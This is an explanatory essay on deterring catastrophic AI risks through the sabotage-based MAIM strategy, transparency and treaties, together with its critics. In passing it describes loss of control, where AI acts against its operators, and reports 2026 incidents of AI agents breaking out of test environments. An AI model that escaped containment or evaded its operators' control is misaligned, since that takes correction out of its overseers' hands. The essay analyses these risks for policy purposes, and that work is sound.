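# Deterrence, transparency and international agreements as ways to prevent catastrophic national-security risks from advanced AI

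## What are the dangers, and what are the three strategies meant to do about them?

Advanced AI systems that write software and speed up scientific research can also help a state overpower its rivals or help a small group carry out an attack, and their operators may one day be unable to stop them. Since 2024, researchers, companies and governments have proposed ways to prevent the worst outcomes. Several proposals combine deterrence, transparency about what developers are building, and international agreements that set limits on AI. Deterrence means discouraging an actor from taking a step by making it expect that the step will fail or do it more harm than good. Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and frontier developers, the few companies or state projects that train the most capable models.

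### Where the combination came from

The combination of deterrence, transparency and international agreements has two main written sources. One is *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan written at the company Gladstone AI for the US State Department to review, though it doesn't represent the department's views. It took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies and AI labs. The plan addresses two catastrophic risks, the weaponization of AI and loss of control, and Harris, Harris and Beall argue that competition among the labs increases both. The United States would first introduce export controls and interim safeguards, and set up an "AI Observatory" to keep the government up to date on the field. Congress would then create a licensing agency and a liability regime. Finally, the United States would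 seek to write the safeguards into international law, with an International AI Agency to check that states comply. The plan includes transparency and international agreements, but none of its five lines of effort involves a threat against a rival state.

That threat came a year later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that states will sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for AI dominance, and that expecting sabotage can deter them all from trying. It calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper's own strategy has three parts: deterrence, nonproliferation (keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists) and competitiveness (for example, making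 chips at home and adopting AI in the military). The deterrence part includes transparency and verification (checking by methods that do not depend on trust). The division into deterrence, transparency and agreements therefore combines the two plans and does not exactly match either.

### Dominance and loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter an all-out attack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome that deterrent too, perhaps by using AI to locate hidden submarines and mobile launchers or to make missile defense work. A rival that sees this coming may attack while it still can, so the danger includes a war started to prevent dominance.

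A country whose AI systems build better AI systems could pull away from its rivals and keep the lead for years, and this first-mover advantage makes a race tempting. No state has such a lead in December 2026, and the case for the danger is mostly an argument about incentives. The part that can be measured is how much AI speeds up AI research.

The same process is one of the main routes to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Companies and armies could also lose control gradually, by handing over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back, or somebody could deliberately release a capable system without safeguards. But Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Suppose one AI does world-class research at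 100 times human speed, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. In theory, the copies could do the work of a million researchers. Even if bottlenecks cut the overall gain to tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and safeguards built for the first generation would have to hold for many later, untested ones. They think loss of control would then be likely.

Rivalry makes officials more willing to risk catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above ten percent if the alternative were losing.

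The best evidence of how close AI is to fully automating research comes from the developers. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October; for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that serve models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which would explain some of the rise. People still came up with most of the central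 ideas behind its recent models.

Use of the agents has grown much faster than measured AI capability. In October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, eleven times the level in May. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's own estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about a sixth higher, though the two cover different periods.

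Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, found no significant overall acceleration. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed human work. The lab's internal index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, up from 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. These details come from iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), which also reports that the assessment drew on a survey of only twelve senior staff, and that Google's cofounder Sergey Brin told an audience around the same time that the company was getting onto the track of self-improvement.

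These gains are small compared with a tenfold speedup. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the companies' data prove that influential forecasts predicted much faster progress than has occurred. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes the more basic objection that handing tasks to AI is different from automating the whole research process, and that Anthropic's own chart still shows the highest level of automation at zero.

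The trend toward automating AI research is harder to dismiss. Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and in September OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown. Specialists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Gladstone AI in the autumn that full self-improvement would begin within three to twelve months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under half. These figures are consistent with a fast-changing process that people still run, but they cannot establish when people will no longer be part of it. The 2026 incidents in which AI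 agents broke out of test environments were not loss of control in the full sense, since people could still stop the agents.

### Terrorists and criminals

One worry is that AI gives small groups abilities that once required a state, above all in biology and hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite limited expertise, and to AI systems that beat experts on tests of virology knowledge. They also think attackers have the advantage in both fields. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread, and the operators of power grids and waterworks can leave known software flaws unpatched for years.

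Knowing virology is rather different from being able to do it in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters switched off, while the rest had only the ordinary internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

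Too few people succeeded for the trial to rule out a benefit from AI. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and people with AI tended to get further before they stalled. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Most important, the models date from mid-2025. The trial is good evidence that those models did not give beginners the skills of a virologist, but weak evidence about the models of December 2026 or what a trained biologist could do with them.

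The evidence on hacking comes from real attacks. On November 24, 2026, three officials of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Attackers were pairing cheap open models with automated tools that security testers use on their own systems. In one case, an agent with only rudimentary instructions broke into a healthcare organization in Argentina within 90 minutes, according to a conference talk by an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, reported in Johnson's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). A security firm has counted 10,848 services on 8,105 machines running such tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those machines may belong to defenders,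 since the tools began as legitimate ones.

The same officials wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. So far, then, AI has made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper. This is far less serious than a terrorist group blacking out a country, but the operators of old infrastructure find good practice hardest to follow. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned that it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

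### What each strategy consists of

Deterrence can work by threatening punishment after the act. The standard example is mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, in which a first strike might succeed but the reply would destroy the attacker too. Deterrence by denial persuades an opponent that the attempt will fail, as when well-patched software discourages a hacker. MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it is finished. Only the threat deters, so once sabotage begins, deterrence has failed and the sabotage is prevention, which is the attack that makes up half of the dominance danger. Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to the nuclear standoff, but a government can wait to punish an offense until everyone has seen it, whereas a government that means to disable a project must judge what the project is for while it is still being built.

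That judgment requires information, and it matters who receives it. A transparency requirement obliges a developer to disclose its risks, safeguards or incidents to the public or to its own government, which can punish a company that lies. No such authority exists between states, so one government opens its facilities or data to another because it has agreed to, or because refusing would look worse. A confidential report to the US government may help American regulators a great deal without reassuring the Chinese government at all.

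A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, while a state can abandon a voluntary measure without breaking any legal duty. States may still break treaties, since no world government enforces them, and a modest voluntary step such as a crisis hotline may last because nobody gains by cutting it off. Hendrycks and colleagues have little hope for a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development, because they think militaries want the capabilities it would rule out and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also doubt treaties without verification or a threat of force. Harris and colleagues give law and an international inspectorate a much larger role, and one of the main disagreements between the two plans is whether agreements need a threat behind them.

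| Danger | Deterrence | Transparency | International agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state gains dominance, or a rival attacks to prevent it | Governments threaten to disable a rival's project | Governments let rivals see what their projects are doing | Governments set limits on the most destabilizing projects |
| Terrorists or criminals misuse AI | Police and intelligence agencies threaten punishment, with little effect on people who are hard to identify or willing to die | Developers report misuse and safeguards to their own government | Governments coordinate controls on chips and dangerous models |
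| Loss of control | Governments threaten rivals who take the gamble; the threat does not reach the AI itself | Developers report incidents and test results | Governments forbid or delay fully automated AI research |

Some real cases will fit more than one row. The NCSC's annual report names Russia, China and other hostile states as the probable source of coming attacks on British infrastructure, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. A state's hackers and a criminal gang can use the same cheap tools against the same waterworks, and a threat of retaliation deters the state only if the victim can tell which of them attacked.

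## How is the threat of sabotage supposed to deter a race to superintelligence?

MAIM works, if it works, by changing what a government expects from a race. Hendrycks and colleagues make the case for this in continuous prose, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. If a rival builds superintelligence, a state's survival is in danger whether the rival keeps control of it or loses control.
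2. States can see large AI projects in other countries.
3. States can disable those projects.
4. Protecting a project against sabotage would take years and cost a great deal.
5. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect to fail.

A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whatever the rival intends. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state can undermine its rivals' security if it controls a superintelligence, and undermines everyone's if it loses control. Promises do little to reduce either danger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, and that even America's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

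This premise also has the least evidence behind it, since nobody knows whether superintelligence would let one state overpower the rest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the technical possibility of such an advantage deeply uncertain, but warns that governments that fear it could still be tempted into preventive conflict. A critique of MAIM, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, bases its reconstruction of the argument on the stronger claim that monopoly control of superintelligence is coming. The argument only requires officials to believe that a monopoly is possible and would be terrible for them.

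MAIM is partly a forecast of what governments will come to fear. The announcement of the paper, *on the rationality of deterring asi*, describes the world as already approaching this kind of standoff. Hendrycks was more careful in Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), where he said he was describing where the world might be later, not how China was thinking at the time.

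The premises that rivals can detect and disable frontier AI projects rest on the projects' size. Hendrycks said in the podcast that a trillion-dollar data center in the desert would show up on satellite images, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He called American AI "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence, because spies could read the companies' internal messages or pressure employees with family in China. Projects of this size are also hard to defend because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

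A government could bury its data centers to protect them from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, adding many more chips later would be nearly impossible, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the government values. Keeping out a superpower's spies would also be hard. Hendrycks said a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals, so a company that dismissed them or demanded security clearances would lose much of the talent it needs to compete.

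The threat of sabotage deters a race only if each government knows that the others can and will sabotage its project. A state that thinks it has hidden its project well enough may still race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a similar "threat of sabotage" regime and agrees that it may arise by default, but says its stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. Hendrycks says the two sides are currently unequal, with China hardly needing to spy more, while the United States should improve both its espionage and its cyberattacks.

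### Why fully automated AI research is the redline

A threat deters only if the other side has some idea of what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI about as capable as a person) as a redline because the term is too vague. They instead propose an activity, fully automated AI research, which excludes today's research, in which AI assists people. They chose it because they think it is the most plausible path to dominance and a plausible path to loss of control, and because it would begin before superintelligence exists, while rivals could still respond.

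The paper's illustration of 10,000 fast copies assumes a tenfold speedup, which is far smaller than the increase in research labor. Hendrycks put OpenAI's research staff at about 200 in March 2025, so the labor of a million researchers would be roughly 5,000 times that workforce. Experiments still take time and chips, however many researchers there are.

Even a tenfold speedup in research could turn a small lead into a large one. If one country is three months ahead when it automates its research, and its rival continues at the old pace, a year later the leader will be more than nine years ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. If the rival instead automates its own research as soon as it reaches the same level, three months after the leader, the gap grows to two and a half years of old-pace progress and stays there. The rival is still only three months behind on the calendar. Whether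 that is enough for dominance depends on what the leader can build and deploy in those three months. This arithmetic gives rivals a strong reason to worry, but it doesn't establish that a lead would last.

Rivals would also want to act early, because at ten times the normal pace, every month they spend deliberating gives the leader ten months of progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider long enough for a response. Critics who expect days or weeks think the redline would come too late.

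For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether regulatory redlines were a good idea, but almost all favored some form of transparency. The sample probably leans toward people who take the subject seriously, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and seven were found through a search of the literature on self-improving AI and related ideas.

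Most of the interviewees who described a path to automation expected gradual progress, from tools that speed up a researcher's work, to systems that handle parts of a project alone, to systems that run the whole research cycle. MAIM's redline is the last of these stages, and figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in autumn 2026 suggest that neither had reached it. Satellites can locate a research facility but can't show whether people still direct the research inside. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use, which would make it harder to tell when a developer crosses the redline.

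An older redline differs by making an exception for human approval. Field and colleagues quote it from a consensus statement from Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." A government could approve fully automated research without breaking that rule, but its rivals would still have the reason for sabotage that MAIM describes.

### The escalation ladder

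If a state approaches the redline, its rivals can respond in several ways, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange on an escalation ladder with five levels. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that with each step, a rival signals that its discomfort is growing and that it is prepared to go further.

Espionage is the lowest level of escalation. Spies collect information from a developer's communications, devices and facilities, but this signals very little, because intelligence agencies spy on important foreign technology anyway. The next level is covert sabotage. A state may steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or secretly degrade training and hardware. It has now decided to slow the project down, but both governments can still pretend that nothing happened. Secrecy limits the diplomatic damage but weakens the warning, since training runs are unpredictable and a developer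 may blame a bad result on bad luck.

Overt cyberattacks that visibly disrupt data centers or their power supply show the developer's government that someone considers the project intolerable. Physical attacks on the same targets are the next step in escalation and signal a willingness to risk war, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they are probably unnecessary. At the highest level, a state attacks many data centers at once or threatens things unrelated to AI, and by then the dispute has become a general conflict.

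### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to arise by default, but they think states will have to maintain it. They first recommend that AI powers explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja defend leaving some ambiguity in these explanations. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying where the line is, and that no rival seems eager to test it.

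The United States had not published such a ladder by the summer of 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still listed the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap. It recommends a detailed and largely classified policy for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement for adversaries. The proposed strategy would threaten sanctions and other penalties against states that steal American models or attack American AI infrastructure. That would protect American projects from sabotage, whereas MAIM requires every superpower's projects, including America's, to remain vulnerable. A government could adopt both only if it treated sabotage of a bid for dominance differently from other attacks, and its rivals agreed on which attacks belonged in each category.

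Other measures limit the damage if deterrence fails. States could develop better cyberattacks so that they rely less on missiles. They could also build large data centers far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos. Hendrycks pointed out in the podcast that a saboteur may attack a nearby power plant, and if that plant also serves a city, an attack meant for one company would cut off the city's power too.

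One surprising recommendation is that states agree not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent is from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that even a rumor of fortification could persuade rivals that a state is about to seek dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage short of a military strike, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

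This is awkward for the rest of the strategy, which requires developers to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Both aims can be met only if security is strong enough to stop a terrorist group but weak enough to let in a superpower. Hendrycks seems to accept this. He said in the podcast that he wasn't asking companies to make their information security strong enough to keep out states. Superpowers would also have to remain much better at hacking than terrorists, and AI that helps small groups hack would narrow that gap.

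The threat of sabotage deters only people who weigh the consequences, so keeping AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments control advanced chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that names the recipient, owners would report reselling or moving chips, and the chips could transmit their approximate location.

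Inspections would help states distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only answers customers' questions. The threat of sabotage gives a government that wants its ordinary data centers left alone a reason to let others inspect them. The paper suggests, in a proposal it calls speculative, that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a facility is building a destabilizing model, without revealing code or secrets. Over time, inspections and jointly controlled off-switches could partly replace espionage and sabotage, respectively.

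### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the parallel as a teaching device and say their argument rests on the particular features of AI.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To retaliate after a nuclear attack | To disable a project before it is finished |
| What the state must find out | Who attacked | What the rival's project is doing |
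| What counts as success | No nuclear war | No destabilizing bid for superintelligence and no war over one |
| How long it must last | As long as the weapons exist | Some years, until states have something more stable |

Popular versions of the argument blur the difference between retaliation and preemption. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article announcing the paper, compares MAIM to the nuclear standoff and says the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation." It also describes the threat as preemptive sabotage. Only preemption fits the theory, because a state that waited for a rival to use superintelligence might have no means left to retaliate.

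Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM also doesn't depend on attribution, meaning the ability to prove who carried out an attack. A developer that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible. They are right about the effect of expecting sabotage, but unattributed sabotage fits badly with the escalation ladder. A government can't use sabotage to signal its growing discomfort if the victim doesn't know which government is responsible, and the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

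MAIM's task is easier because the standoff is meant to be temporary. Nuclear deterrence has had to hold for most of a century, while Hendrycks and colleagues want a standoff that gives states time to set up inspections and agreements. Hendrycks suggested that states might much later allow superintelligence under multilateral control, with a clear plan for sharing the benefits. Still, a few years are enough for one project to escape sabotage, and if the premise about dominance is correct, a single failure could be decisive.

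### The strategies that Hendrycks and colleagues reject

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as an alternative to three other strategies. One is a hands-off policy, whose supporters oppose mandatory safety tests and export controls on chips, and want American companies to keep publishing the weights of advanced models. These supporters believe that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that it helps attackers more in biology and in attacks on infrastructure, so they think the policy would arm terrorists and rivals. Hendrycks still expects companies to move as fast as they can, and would like states to compete over robots, drones and chip factories instead of over who gets superintelligence first.

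A voluntary moratorium would stop AI development either at once or when tests find a dangerous ability such as hacking. "Superintelligence Strategy" says armed forces are unlikely to respect one, but expresses hope that the standoff under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) might have a similar effect by postponing superintelligence. Under MAIM, a state that pressed ahead would face sabotage, whereas breaking a voluntary moratorium would carry no penalty.

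Hendrycks and colleagues argue mainly against trying to win the race outright. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project for advanced AI, modeled on the program that built the atomic bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, in plain view of satellites, and consider what might follow. China might sabotage it. If China held back, either country might pull ahead, and either might lose control of its AI. Even if the United States won the race and kept control but gained no decisive weapon, Beijing would treat the attempt as a severe escalation. They judge extreme escalation to be the typical outcome, though they don't assign probabilities to these scenarios.

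The Manhattan Project remains a popular comparison in Washington. The November 2025 executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up scientific research with AI, compared the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to the Common Dreams opinion article *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). In September 2026, President Trump told a reporter that "Whoever wins AI wins." The Genesis Mission is not a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, but foreign analysts have to judge American intentions partly from such language.

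## Would the threat of sabotage hold?

A government planning to sabotage a rival's project needs better evidence than speeches, and critics doubt that it could get enough. The main critiques of MAIM appeared between March and August 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered them together that September. The critics mostly attack MAIM as a forecast of what states will do, but Hendrycks and Khoja often respond by defending it as advice about what states should do.

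### Can governments see enough?

In his AI Frontiers critique, Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies would be counting the wrong things. Chips, data centers and computing power are fairly easy to track, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

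Arnold worries about two kinds of error. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and sabotage it needlessly. Or they might miss a new model design and let China win. A government that believes it would lose its independence by making the second mistake will tend to risk the first. Arnold adds that at least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, that a government may plant false information to make its project look weak, and that spying to monitor a rival is hard to distinguish from spying to copy it.

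Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would cause the problem with or without MAIM. They say MAIM's inspections and talks would help. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM makes matters worse, but it does not answer Arnold's main point, because a threat deters little if the government making it cannot find the target.

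The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, however, because a cheap model that surprises the market falls far short of a bid for dominance. Hendrycks expects such a bid to require thousands of AI researchers running at once, and therefore many chips. Arnold's objection is most serious for a country that already has the chips and only has to change how it uses them.

### Is the redline usable?

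David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the essay, but it gives only his own views. Three of the conditions concern the redline: nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, rivals can monitor it, and governments can communicate it clearly. Abecassis thinks a redline at fully automated AI research does badly on all three.

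A redline at automated AI research comes too late, because a system that can automate research may be a short step from a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. A developer could also get around the redline by "salami slicing," automating a little more each month so that its rivals never have a clear reason to act. An earlier redline would be hard to draw, since a model trained to write better software also becomes better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict how good it will be. Abecassis also finds the argument circular, because MAIM's threat is supposed to secure inspections, but without inspections a government doesn't know when to carry out the threat.

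Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has never needed exact lines. Courts enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably," and states can use mild sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. If full automation turns out to be too late a redline, they say, inspections would let states enforce earlier ones. Oscar Delaney, who had criticized MAIM with Peter Wildeford, later made a similar case for ambiguity in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, he writes, but it would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

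A vague line can deter, as its defenders say, but it should work better against a sudden leap than against a series of small steps. Both governments know when a jet crosses a border, but the automated share of AI research is rising gradually, as OpenAI's figures for 2026 show, and no percentage marks the moment to act. Whether the redline comes too late depends on how fast automated research would move, which nobody has yet observed.

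Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest a partial way out of the circle. They write that a rival which fortifies its project and rejects demands for transparency will have confirmed its belligerent intentions. A government could make these the trigger for sabotage, because it can see a refusal, and often a bunker, without inspection. But companies also harden their buildings and keep secrets to stop thieves. Abecassis would move the redline back to chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. That line would be much easier to monitor, but it would hold back advanced AI in general, including its benefits.

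### Does sabotage cost more than stopping?

A week after the paper appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the think tank RAND made perhaps the neatest objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They pointed out that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it has little reason to give in.

Suppose a government thinks its project has a probability *p* of surviving sabotage. Let *V* be the value of winning and *L* whatever the government loses through sabotage beyond what it would have lost by stopping. Racing is better than stopping when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If *L* is zero, as the objection implies, any chance of survival justifies racing. If the chance of survival is one in five, the threat deters the government only if *L* is more than a quarter of *V*, which is a large loss when winning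 means world dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. The racer would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking attacks, and would reveal its intentions. All of this may be true, but it supports the claim that MAIM can slow a race, which is weaker than the claim that it can deter one.

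The redline itself is a better answer to the RAND objection. The objection assumes that giving in means giving up the whole program, but under MAIM a state would have to give up only fully automated research. A developer that crosses the redline risks the products, customers and human-led research it could have kept by staying below it, so *L* may be large after all. The objection is more damaging to Abecassis's earlier redline, because a state that obeyed it would have much less left to lose.

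Abecassis raises a related worry, that sabotage only delays a project and that delay is a weak threat against a government hoping for dominance. This worry carries less weight when the leader's margin is small. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States. By December 2026 the gap was about three months, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which compared the best Chinese open-weight model with the best closed models on public sale. With a three-month gap, a six-month delay would put the leader behind, provided that nobody was sabotaging the follower too. Equal delays to both countries would only slow the race.

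### Can sabotage do lasting damage?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and judge that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Reliability is one of the three it may lack. A nuclear strike is almost certain to devastate its target, but a developer can rebuild a sabotaged data center, move its training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. Abecassis adds that engineers watch training closely and can restore a copy saved before the damage. Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

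Hendrycks and Khoja say that this is the wrong standard for judging a strategy of preemption, and again point to how exposed AI projects are. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, argued that even stealing a model's weights is a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals.

The reply deals with several items on the list, but it doesn't show that a project that is easy to damage would be slow to recover. Sabotage also involves a trade-off between secrecy and effect, which Karl Mueller of RAND describes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. A government probably cannot make sabotage both safe for itself and decisive, because an attack subtle enough to deny may do only limited harm, while nobody could bomb American data centers anonymously.

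Even limited sabotage could be very useful to the saboteur. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would cost so little that a state might try them despite poor odds. Delaney points out that China could also tamper with an American model, or just claim to have done so, to make the United States afraid to trust the model with military work. On this evidence, sabotage looks like a good way to cause friction, but it is doubtful that it would stop a determined superpower.

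### Could the threat start a war?

A state that threatens sabotage may itself be deterred by the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity by citing American hints of a nuclear response to cyberattacks, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that these hints also discourage the sabotage that MAIM relies on. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. If they did attempt sabotage, they might act on bad intelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side scrutinizing the other almost to the point of paranoia. In Mazarr's view, MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War rested on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike.

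Hendrycks and Khoja call the bid for dominance the real aggression and sabotage a form of self-defense. Few people today treat an AI project as an act of war, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also think the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Russia, for instance, has a weak AI industry and might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

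*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons both for and against expecting preventive war. Policymakers have never dealt with superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over seemingly harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and leaders might take such a risk again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

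The reasons for doubting that a war would happen are also reasons to doubt that MAIM would work. An official who thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't bomb a data center to prevent it, and won't convincingly threaten to sabotage one either.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down. The chance that all three happen is about 25 percent.

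The same numbers imply a chance of about 17 percent that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is uncomfortably close to the chance of success. That outcome doesn't necessarily mean war, since the United States might carry on in better-protected data centers. Delaney's figures are personal guesses, and they partly leave out the case MAIM's supporters hope for, in which the threat is so convincing that nobody has to carry it out.

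Hendrycks and Khoja have a good case that a race without agreed rules would also be dangerous, but they are less convincing when they compare MAIM only with such a race. Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their societies harder to disrupt, and MAIM would need to be compared with that approach too.

### Would the first state to superintelligence dominate?

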